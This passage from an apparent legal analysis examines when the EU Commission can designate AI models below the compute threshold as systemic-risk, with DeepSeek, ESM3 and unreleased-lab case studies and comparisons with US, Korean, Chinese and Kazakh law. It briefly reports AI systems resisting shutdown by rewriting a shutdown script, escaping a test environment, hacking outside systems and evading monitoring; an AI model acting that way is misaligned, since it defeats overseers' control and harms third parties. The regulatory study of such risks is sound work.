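After a designation, the Commission must add the model to its published list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 gives the provider no time to prepare for its new duties. By contrast, OpenAI had about four months to comply after the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act.

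The provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months. Its request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months. The Commission must consider each request but does not have to reassess the model. The provider's duties continue in the meantime.

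New reasons might include a sharp fall in the number of users. A provider could also argue that the leading models have improved so much that its own is no longer equivalent to them. For a model designated because of its capabilities, this argument should get stronger over time, since the standard in Article 51 rises with the state of the art. A provider that only disagrees with the original tests has no new reason and would have to go to court.

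### Changing the criteria by delegated act

The Commission can also change the rules for future cases. It can adjust the compute threshold under Article 51(3) and amend Annex XIII under Article 52(4) by "specifying and updating" the criteria. Both changes require a delegated act under Article 97, which takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either institution can extend that period by another three months.

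Such an act could settle many of the uncertainties in the annex. It could define autonomy as the length of task a model completes without help, set a number of end-users for point (g), or state whether a business that merely has access to a model counts as a user. It is less clear whether the Commission could add a new criterion, such as use in critical infrastructure. Lawmakers expressly allowed the Commission to add entries to the Act's list of high-risk uses, but they did not use the word "add" for Annex XIII.

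The Commission also could not use this power to make designation automatic. For example, lawmakers would have to amend Article 51 before every model with 20 million users could be classified as posing systemic risk without an individual decision.

The compute threshold had not changed by July 2026, and it is unclear whether the Commission has begun preparing a delegated act on either the threshold or Annex XIII.

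### Challenging a designation in court

A provider can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul a designation. It has two months from learning of the decision, plus ten days that EU procedure adds for distance. A provider notified on 1 March 2027 would have to sue by about 11 May, but could not ask the Commission to reassess the designation until September. Providers therefore have to decide whether to sue before they can request reassessment.

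Going to court does not suspend the duties. The provider would have to apply separately for a suspension, as Amazon did after its designation under the Digital Services Act. Amazon won a partial suspension in September 2023, but the Vice-President of the Court of Justice overturned it in March 2024.

Two rulings on that law from 2025 show how judges might approach an AI designation. The first concerned Zalando, an online shop that sells its own goods and hosts other sellers. Only the hosting makes it an online platform. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that the Commission counted all of the site's 83 million monthly users, while Zalando put the relevant number at about 30 million, based on the other sellers' share of sales. The General Court ruled for the Commission because Zalando could not show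 which users had seen the other sellers' information.

A similar problem could arise if an AI provider had 15,000 business customers but could not tell how many were in the EU. The Commission might want to count them all, but a court might be less willing to hold the missing figures against the provider, which, unlike Zalando, had no duty to collect them.

Zalando also argued that the rules on counting users were too uncertain, partly because the Commission had never adopted a delegated act to explain them. *Zalando v Commission* (2025), by the law firm A&L Goodbody, reports that the court rejected this argument. EU law requires rules to be clear and precise, but not to remove all doubt about their meaning. An AI provider would therefore probably fail if it argued that the Commission must define "autonomy" by delegated act before designating anyone. The Commission would still need to explain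 in its decision how it interpreted and measured autonomy.

Amazon challenged the law itself, arguing among other things that the extra duties violated its freedom to conduct a business. The General Court accepted that the duties interfered with this freedom but found the interference justified, and dismissed the case on 19 November 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025), a press release on the ruling, emphasises the EU legislature's "broad discretion". For such choices, the court asks only whether a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

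Amazon argued in the case that lawmakers should have used "qualitative" criteria instead of a simple user threshold. The General Court of the European Union noted that the Commission had considered such criteria and rejected them because judging platforms case by case could create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. Annex XIII requires this kind of case-by-case assessment. The ruling does not suggest that this is unlawful, but a provider could quote the Commission's own concerns when challenging a poorly explained decision.

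In Amazon's case, the Commission benefited from discretion that belonged to the lawmakers. In a dispute over Annex XIII, the court would also have to review the Commission's own assessment of a particular model. The Court of Justice set out the usual approach to reviewing complex assessments in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case. Judges leave the Commission some room for judgment, but check that its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support its conclusion.

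Suppose the Commission found that a model was as autonomous as the leading ones because they all completed about 60% of a set of tasks. A court would be unlikely to decide for itself whether those were the best tasks to use. But it could well annul the decision if the Commission had given the model better scaffolding than the others, left out tests in which the model did badly, or ignored the provider's explanation of the results. The Commission would therefore need to record how it ran each test and why it discounted any evidence against designation.

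The Court of Justice may revise some of this guidance, because Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). Zalando argues, among other grounds, that the General Court reversed the burden of proof and breached Zalando's rights of defence (MLex, *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal*, 2026). If Zalando wins on the burden of proof, the Commission will find it harder to rely on gaps in a provider's figures.

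Amazon has appealed too, and so has the Commission, even though it won the case. MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission objects to the General Court's decision to let Amazon challenge certain provisions of the law in its case against the designation. If the Commission succeeds, AI providers challenging a designation may also find it harder to attack the duties that follow from it. They could still contest the Commission's evidence and reasoning.

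## Which models below the compute threshold could be designated?

The Commission can designate a model under Annex XIII only if the model is general-purpose, its provider has placed it on the EU market, and its capabilities or impact, judged by the seven criteria, are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Whether a model meets these conditions varies across the types that the compute threshold is most likely to miss: efficient models with downloadable weights, small models that work well as agents, specialised scientific models, and models that a laboratory never releases.

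### DeepSeek's open-weight models

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trains strong models with comparatively little computation and lets anyone download most of them. It saves computation partly by using a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. The usual formula for estimating training compute, six operations per parameter per token, therefore has to count only the parameters active for each token. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count all of a model's parameters in this formula, but only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

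The table applies the formula to figures DeepSeek has published, including those in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The estimates cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
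| V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% |

V3 was the basis for R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. DeepSeek says R1's further training took about 5% as much hardware time as V3's training, so R1 was also far below the threshold. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest reasoning models, and would have been a natural candidate for designation, but the Commission could not designate any model until 2 August 2025. Leading models are now much more capable than both V3 and R1, so a finding of equivalent capabilities is implausible today.

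V4-Pro is harder to place because its estimated training compute is only 3% below the threshold, and the guidelines allow a provider's estimate to be wrong by up to 30%. The formula also leaves out the compute used to relate tokens to one another across long texts, and V4-Pro can handle texts of a million tokens. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. The guidelines count the final model's training but may not count the specialists'. The omitted compute probably adds more than the roughly 3% needed to put V4-Pro above 10^25 operations, but only DeepSeek's records could confirm this.

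In that case the Act already presumes that V4-Pro has high-impact capabilities, so the Commission doesn't need Annex XIII. DeepSeek should have notified the Commission, and could have argued at the same time that the model is not among the most advanced. *DeepSeek-V4* would support that argument with its estimate that V4-Pro's reasoning is three to six months behind the leading models.

These models are almost certainly on the EU market. DeepSeek offers them through its website and API and publishes weights mainly under the permissive MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Under the guidelines, a model is placed on the market when it is first uploaded to a public repository for download in the EU, even if it is free. A developer outside Europe can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU, but the MIT licence contains no such exclusion. If its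 models were classified as posing systemic risk, DeepSeek would also have to appoint a representative in the EU, which a European company would not. This requirement applies to providers outside the EU, and the exemption for open-source models ends when a model enters the systemic-risk class.

DeepSeek is not publicly known to have notified the Commission, but it may have done so, since providers need not announce their notifications. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek received one of the AI Office's first information requests. These went to more than 30 providers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), but the Commission did not publish the full list.

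On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). These are close to the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice, but the resemblance is not evidence that DeepSeek has notified a model or accepts the Act's extra duties. A company can adopt the same categories for many reasons, and the policy also refers to a Chinese framework published by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

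The policy could still matter as evidence. DeepSeek will assign each unreleased model to one of three tiers in each area of risk:

- L1, if the model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model;
- L2, if it matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed models;
- L3, if it matches or exceeds the leading models.

The definition of L3 closely resembles the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. If DeepSeek put a model in L3 for cyberattacks, the Commission could cite the company's own assessment, although that assessment would cover only one field, not the model's capabilities as a whole. DeepSeek will release the weights of an L3 model only after preparing written records of its safety assessment, so the Commission should have documents to request.

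DeepSeek also recognises that open release changes the risk, because the filters a company applies to requests on its own service do not come with downloaded weights. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek will therefore test every model intended for open release without those filters. In an outside test by Concordia AI, ChinaTechNews reports, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. This result is evidence of a tendency, so it would do more to explain the risk of an open model than to prove equivalent capabilities.

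### A smaller model that works well as an agent

V4.1-Flash is a better example of what the compute threshold misses. It took less than half of V4-Pro's estimated pre-training compute but is the stronger agent. The table shows results published by DeepSeek, as percentages, alongside those of Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
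| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 62.7 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 87.9 | 90.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| AutomationBench (office work) | 43.2 | 54.8 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks needing expert scientific knowledge) | 12.4 | 31.2 | 51.8 | 39.9 |
| ExploitGym (attacks on software) | 5.4 | 15.3 | 22.1 | 33.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.4 | 90.9 | 93.4 | 94.1 |

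V4.1-Flash matches or slightly exceeds the two American models on routine work, but falls well behind them on the hardest technical tasks, including attacks on software. Those tasks matter more for systemic risk. DeepSeek's other model, V4-Pro, does slightly better than V4.1-Flash on the science questions, so a regulator who looked only at that kind of test would wrongly conclude that V4-Pro is the more capable agent.

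The Commission could not rely on these figures alone. DeepSeek ran its own model mostly in a minimal version of its own agent software, so the comparison may not be like for like. DeepSeek also restricted internet access, among other precautions against cheating, but still saw the model take apart pieces of the operating system to look for weaknesses during a cybersecurity test. However, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that performance on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 held up across eight configurations from six families of scaffolding, which supports treating the model's autonomy as a property of the model rather than of one company's software.

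### Why a smaller model can keep up

Part of the explanation is distillation, in which a student model learns from one or more stronger teacher models. In DeepSeek's method, the student generates its own answer to a task. At each step, a teacher calculates a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student learns much more from each token than a model trained only on which token came next in a text, and it learns from the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. DeepSeek used more than 40 teachers for V4.1-Flash, choosing the best for each field.

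Training the teacher models can take far more computation than training the student model, but the guidelines do not add it to the student's total. They count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer later discards. They exclude the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a provider may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text.

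Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 200 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^25 operations. The teacher then writes 5 trillion tokens of private training text, and the developer keeps the best trillion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this step adds 2 × 10^24. A student with 10 billion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens in total, including the selected text, which takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The student's legal total is:

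2 × 10^24 + 1.2 × 10^24 = 3.2 × 10^24 operations

The student model's total training compute is less than a third of the threshold, although it learned from a teacher model trained with almost five times the threshold. If the developer made all the synthetic text public, the student's total would fall to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but its abilities would not change.

Computation during use further weakens the link between training compute and capability. V4.1-Flash has a setting that controls how long it works on a task. Raising it from 25 to 100 increased the model's result on DeepSWE from 66.0% to 74.2%, and the model produced roughly 2.5 times as much output across the tests. The increase closed an eight-percentage-point gap with Opus 5. A user can therefore close a gap in capability without bringing the model closer to the threshold.

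Before its later training, V4.1-Flash was already comparable to V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, which DeepSeek attributes partly to better data. The Commission could take data quality into account under point (b) of Annex XIII.

### Whether V4.1-Flash is equivalent to the leading models

V4.1-Flash is clearly general-purpose, since it generates text and took far more than 10^23 operations to train. It is also on the market, as downloadable weights and through DeepSeek's API. The difficulty is showing that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to the "high-impact capabilities" the AI Act uses to define systemic risk.

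Article 51 would require the Commission to compare the model with the most advanced ones. The results on everyday agent tasks would support designation, but DeepSeek could point to the gap on expert tasks and attacks on software. That gap has probably widened since the summer, because Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models.

The Commission would have a much easier case using the comparison suggested by recital 111, with models just above the compute threshold. V4-Pro is about as close to such a model as the Commission could find, and V4.1-Flash beats it on every agent test in the table, by almost 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If a model trained with about 10^25 operations belongs in the class, a more capable agent from the same company seems to belong there too. A designation on this basis would be reasonable, but DeepSeek would probably argue in court that Article 51's stricter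 standard applies.

If DeepSeek's model were widely used in the EU, the case for designation would depend less on a disputed comparison of capabilities. However, DeepSeek's own usage figures would leave out people who download the weights and run the model themselves.

### Models that another company has improved

Open weights also let other companies turn a model into a better agent. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

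A third of V4.1-Flash's training compute is about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. A company could use 5 × 10^23 operations for additional agent training, which might improve the model considerably, and stay below that limit. The Commission would then have to argue that the one-third test is only indicative and that the model's capabilities changed significantly anyway. Otherwise, DeepSeek would remain the only provider the Commission could address, even though another company made the improvement.

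The limit is much lower if the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, the guidelines set it at a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The same modification could therefore make a company a provider if the original developer doesn't disclose its compute, but not if the developer publishes its figures, as DeepSeek does.

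A very large modification could make designation unnecessary, because the guidelines count the computation used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds on. If a company added 6 × 10^24 operations to V4.1-Flash, the total would be about 1.03 × 10^25, and the Act would presume that the new model had high-impact capabilities.

### ESM3, a specialised protein model

A model can be dangerous in one field without being among the most capable overall. The protein model ESM3 represents a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and function as tokens. It predicts whatever the user leaves blank, so a biologist can specify part of a protein and have the model design the rest.

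Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that providers of models like ESM3 should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and conclude that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They base these judgements on the model's documentation, not on experiments. They acknowledge that some researchers expect biological tools to add little to the risk because an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory.

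ESM3 fits parts of Annex XIII well. It works with biological sequences, the annex's example of a specialised input or output, and it was among the leading models for protein design when it was released in 2024.

The case is weaker on compute than the paper suggests. The paper attributes 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and reports 771 billion training tokens. The standard formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations for those numbers. For the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, it gives 4.5 × 10^23. This is much closer, and the actual total could match the published figure if the model saw much of the data more than once. The published figure therefore almost certainly belongs to the largest version.

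Qureshi and colleagues base their analysis on the smallest version, the only one that anyone can download. That version would have had to train on all 771 billion tokens about 15 times to reach even 10^23 operations, so it probably fails the Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model on compute alone. The largest version passes the compute part of the test, but users can reach it only through an API with safety filters, so it is harder to misuse.

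The weakest step in the argument is the claim that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. The best support for it is recital 98, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision at scale, should be considered to display significant generality. ESM3 can also generate protein sequences, predict protein shapes, find a sequence that folds into a given shape, and label protein functions. Other software can build on all of these abilities.

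The guidelines, however, suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose AI model. Part of their indicative test is whether a model can generate language, images or video, and ESM3 cannot. The guidelines emphasize language because a model can do a wide range of things with it, including communicating, storing knowledge and reasoning. They also give a model trained only to simulate physical systems as an example that falls outside the definition. Qureshi and colleagues concede that ESM3 does not seem to qualify under this approach.

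ESM3 is unlikely to qualify as general-purpose under the guidelines' exception for models that fail the test but have a wide enough range of abilities, because its tasks all concern proteins. If different tasks within one field were enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and temperature could also qualify, and the Commission has rejected the view that such models are general-purpose.

Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences also does not show that biological models such as ESM3 are general-purpose. The mention would still have an effect if it covered only language models that can also read and write protein sequences. Such a model would easily meet the definition of a general-purpose model, so it is a better candidate for designation than ESM3.

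Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3, preferably while revising its guidelines. It could do both without new legislation, but a court would have to accept the broader reading. Amending Article 51 to let the Commission designate models under Annex XIII even if they are not general-purpose would be legally safer but much slower. Qureshi and colleagues also mention the EU's export controls and its proposed Biotech Act, which could deal with biological models directly.

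Even a successful designation might have no effect until August 2027, because ESM3 is old enough to benefit from the Act's transitional rules.

### Unreleased models inside a laboratory

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to the computer systems of three outside organisations during testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Few test results could be stronger evidence of autonomy, yet the Commission may be unable to designate the models responsible.

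The obstacle to designating unreleased models is the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes unreleased models that developers use for research, development or prototyping. A developer also becomes a provider under the Act only by placing a model on the market. Huxiu argues that these two rules leave a gap, because the models that got out of control were in internal testing and their developers did not intend to release them. Lawyers cited by Constantin also think the Act does not cover testing.

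If that is right, even strong evidence under Annex XIII makes no difference, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. The automatic route has the same limit, so a model trained with 10^26 operations and used only for research would be outside the class, even though its training compute is ten times the threshold.

But the exclusion probably does not cover everything a developer does internally. The guidelines treat the developer's later changes to a model as part of that model's lifecycle. Suppose a company releases a model in March, trains it further, and tests an experimental version in June. The June version is part of a model already on the market, so the company cannot rely on the exclusion merely because customers never received that version. It could still rely on the exclusion for a model from a new pre-training run until it released that model.

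The guidelines also treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory that relied on an unreleased model to run its customer service would probably meet the first condition. One that used it to write most of the code for its commercial products might too, though it could argue that its engineers could do the work without it. Using a model only in safety tests would not count as placing it on the market.

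The guidelines refer to the use of a model for internal processes, and a model's escape during a test is an accident rather than a use. This weakens the argument that a test affects people's rights once the model breaks into a system containing their data. A court might also hesitate to let an accident determine retroactively whether a company had placed its model on the market.

Whether the developer plans to release a model also matters. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release. This makes sense for a model that will be put on the market, since the duty to notify can begin before training ends, but it is harder to justify for a model that the developer does not intend to release.

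The public does not know which of these descriptions fits the models in the two incidents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not tell journalists in September which versions were available in the EU. The Commission's spokesperson did say, though, that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

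The Commission has so far relied on requests for information. Constantin, citing Euronews, reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The AI Office's first requests to providers of advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

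These inquiries do not depend on designating the models that escaped, because OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly provide other models already in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission can check whether they meet their duties for those. Poor containment in one test may indicate that a company's security is inadequate more generally. The guidelines also require providers to report serious cyberattacks connected with a model. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) links to an earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. A company may report an incident out of caution, so the notification does not establish that the Act covered the model.

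Designation would make the most difference for a small, unreleased model that a company used in essential internal work. The Commission could consider such a model to be on the market even though it was below the compute threshold. But the Commission would have difficulty learning that the model existed, because the company would probably have no duty to notify the Commission about it.

### Results for each candidate

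The table compares the candidates. Only the third row has plausible answers to all three questions for a publicly known model below the threshold.

| Model | General-purpose? | On the EU market? | Evidence under Annex XIII | Prospect of designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Yes | Yes | Strong in early 2025, but the models are now far behind | Poor |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Yes | Yes | Pre-training at about 97% of the threshold; weak on the hardest agent tasks | Probably unnecessary, because its full compute probably exceeds the threshold |
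| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Yes | Yes | Matches leading models of summer 2026 on routine agent work, but not on the hardest tasks | Good under recital 111's standard, uncertain under Article 51's |
| ESM3, smallest version | Probably not | Probably | Works with biological sequences; anyone can download it; very low compute | Very poor |
| ESM3, largest version | Probably not | Probably, through an API | Works with biological sequences; about 10^24 operations | Poor unless the Commission and the courts accept a broader meaning of "generality" |
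| Unreleased model used only for research | No, because of the exclusion | No | Possibly very strong evidence of autonomy | None until release |
| Unreleased model used in essential internal work | Probably | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Depends on the model; outsiders can see little of it | Possible, if the Commission learns of the model |

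## Is this the only trigger in frontier AI law that responds to autonomy?

Among enacted laws aimed at the most advanced models, Annex XIII appears to contain the only trigger that mentions a model's autonomy. A bill in the US Congress contains a much stronger trigger, but it has not been enacted. Kazakhstan's law classifies AI systems by how independently they make decisions, but it applies to all AI systems, not just the most advanced models. The case for designating V4.1-Flash rests largely on its results as an agent, and under most other laws on advanced AI, those results would not affect whether its developer had extra duties.

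### Trigger, risk and duty

Autonomy can appear in a law's trigger, in its definition of the risk, or in the duties it creates. The trigger determines whether a developer has any duties, the definition determines which dangers it must look for, and the duties determine what it must do about them. For example, a building code might name fire as the danger and require sprinklers, but apply only to buildings over 20 metres tall. Its trigger would be height, even though the code is about fire.

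Another law's trigger responds to autonomy, as Annex XIII does, if changing a model's autonomy can change its legal status while almost everything else stays the same. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations that mostly answers questions, then uses another 10^23 operations to teach it to complete two-day software projects without help. Under the EU AI Act, this improvement could lead the Commission to designate the model, even though its training compute has risen by only 2.5%. The improvement would not affect the model's status under a law that relies on compute alone, even if that law mentions loss of control many times.

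### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its thresholds are based on training compute and developer revenue, neither of which depends on what a model can do without human direction. The law covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That is ten times the EU's threshold, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

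The statute nevertheless mentions autonomy when it defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", much as the EU Act defines an AI system. A model with almost no autonomy still meets this definition, so the phrase excludes very little.

Autonomy matters much more in the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

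- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model could provide the weapons help by answering questions, but the other two items describe a model acting without effective human control. Accordingly, a large developer's published safety framework must cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

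SB 53's closest equivalent to an autonomy trigger is its incident-reporting rule, under which a model's unsupervised conduct can require its developer to file a report. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

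This duty still applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The statute encourages reports for smaller foundation models but doesn't require them. The conditions for reporting are also narrow. The OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI would have had to report the escape mainly if the agent had deceived the company in the way the statute describes.

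California's SB 53 covers some autonomous models that the EU cannot designate, such as very large models used only for research. A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it begins training a large enough model, whether or not it plans to release it. However, SB 53 does not cover small agents on the market, which the Commission may be able to designate.

California's legislators wrote in the statute's findings that models their trigger doesn't cover, such as those from smaller companies or behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The statute gives no official the power to add such a model. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can adopt its recommendations.

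The department's instructions help explain why autonomy is missing from the trigger. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that a law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. An autonomy test would do badly on timing and simplicity but could be easier to verify than a compute test. Anyone with access to a model can test it as an agent, while often only the developer knows how much compute was used in training, as the uncertainty over DeepSeek V4-Pro shows.

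New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has almost the same structure. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The original Act applied to models that had both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The amendments replaced this test with California's. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* gives the amended thresholds as 10^26 operations for a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue for the developers with the heaviest duties.

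The two states also define catastrophic risk identically, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Under the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025, a model autonomously doing something no user had requested could have counted as a safety incident. The final incident definition, set out in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, uses California's narrower wording on loss of control and deception.

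A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act. It probably cannot use those rules to extend the Act to smaller models, because implementing rules cannot normally replace a statute's definitions.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties for advanced AI apply to systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold set by presidential decree. The decree set it at 10^26 operations and left the science ministry to narrow the group further, taking account of technical progress and risk. Providers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have arrangements for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

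A system has to meet both the compute test and the ministry's criteria, so the ministry could use autonomy only to exempt systems. For example, it could release a very large system from the duties if it treated low autonomy as a sign of low risk. A system trained with 10^25 operations would fail the compute test and stay exempt, however autonomous it was.

The Korean Act also defines an AI system as one with varying levels of autonomy and adaptability, two of the terms in point (e) of Annex XIII. As in California, any level is enough to meet the definition. Separate duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which the Act identifies mainly by its field of use. One of these duties limits autonomy by requiring operators to arrange human oversight.

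China appears to have no binding rule that singles out frontier models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. This trigger depends on a service's influence, so it is closer to Annex XIII's criteria on reach than to autonomy.

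Loss of human control appears in Chinese guidance, including the second version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025. But that framework is not binding, and neither is the framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that DeepSeek mentions in its risk policy. The conclusion is less certain for China than for California or New York, because Chinese authorities spread their requirements over many measures and technical standards.

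### Kazakhstan's three classes of autonomy

Kazakhstan's AI law gives autonomy a more prominent place than any of these. The president signed it on 17 November 2025, and it came into force on 18 January 2026, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). An unofficial translation of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that Article 17 classifies AI systems in three ways. Owners sort them into minimal, medium and high risk, based on the damage that a failure could cause. The article separates open, closed and local systems according to how people use them. It also divides systems by their independence in making decisions and their effect on the user:

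- low autonomy, where the system produces recommendations or forecasts and a person always makes the final choice;
- medium autonomy, where the system makes decisions but a person can correct or cancel them;
- high autonomy, where human correction or cancellation is "completely excluded or technically impossible".

The classes depend on whether people can override a system, and very little on its capabilities. An agent built on a leading model might complete a two-day software project alone, but it has only medium autonomy if its user can reject the work. A small model that blocks payments has high autonomy if nobody can reverse its decisions. Annex XIII would rank the leading model as more autonomous than the small one, because point (e) includes autonomy in the evaluation of a model's capabilities.

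The Kazakh law is also not a frontier AI law. Article 17 covers AI systems in general and contains no compute threshold or comparison with the most advanced models. The law defines an AI model as software developed "to perform specialized tasks", whereas the EU can designate only general-purpose models. Lawyers writing for the legal publisher Chambers warn of an "autonomy trap" for recommender systems on content and shopping platforms. Most of those systems are far from the frontier.

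Article 17 also attaches few legal consequences to the autonomy classes. It leaves the rules for creating and operating highly autonomous systems to other Kazakh laws, and sets no separate duties for low or medium autonomy. The documentation an owner must keep depends on the system's effect on security, people's rights and public order. An earlier draft would apparently have banned fully autonomous systems, judging by Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI*, but the enacted law's list of prohibited systems does not include them.

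Annex XIII is therefore not the only provision in AI law that classifies by autonomy, since Kazakhstan's law does so too. The narrower claim about frontier models still holds, because the Kazakh law applies to a frontier model only through a system that someone has built on it, as it would to any other AI.

### The revoked US executive order

The United States briefly had a federal rule that came closer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their work on "dual-use foundation models", including how they protected the models and the results of safety tests. The order defined these as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One of its three examples was a model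 that could evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

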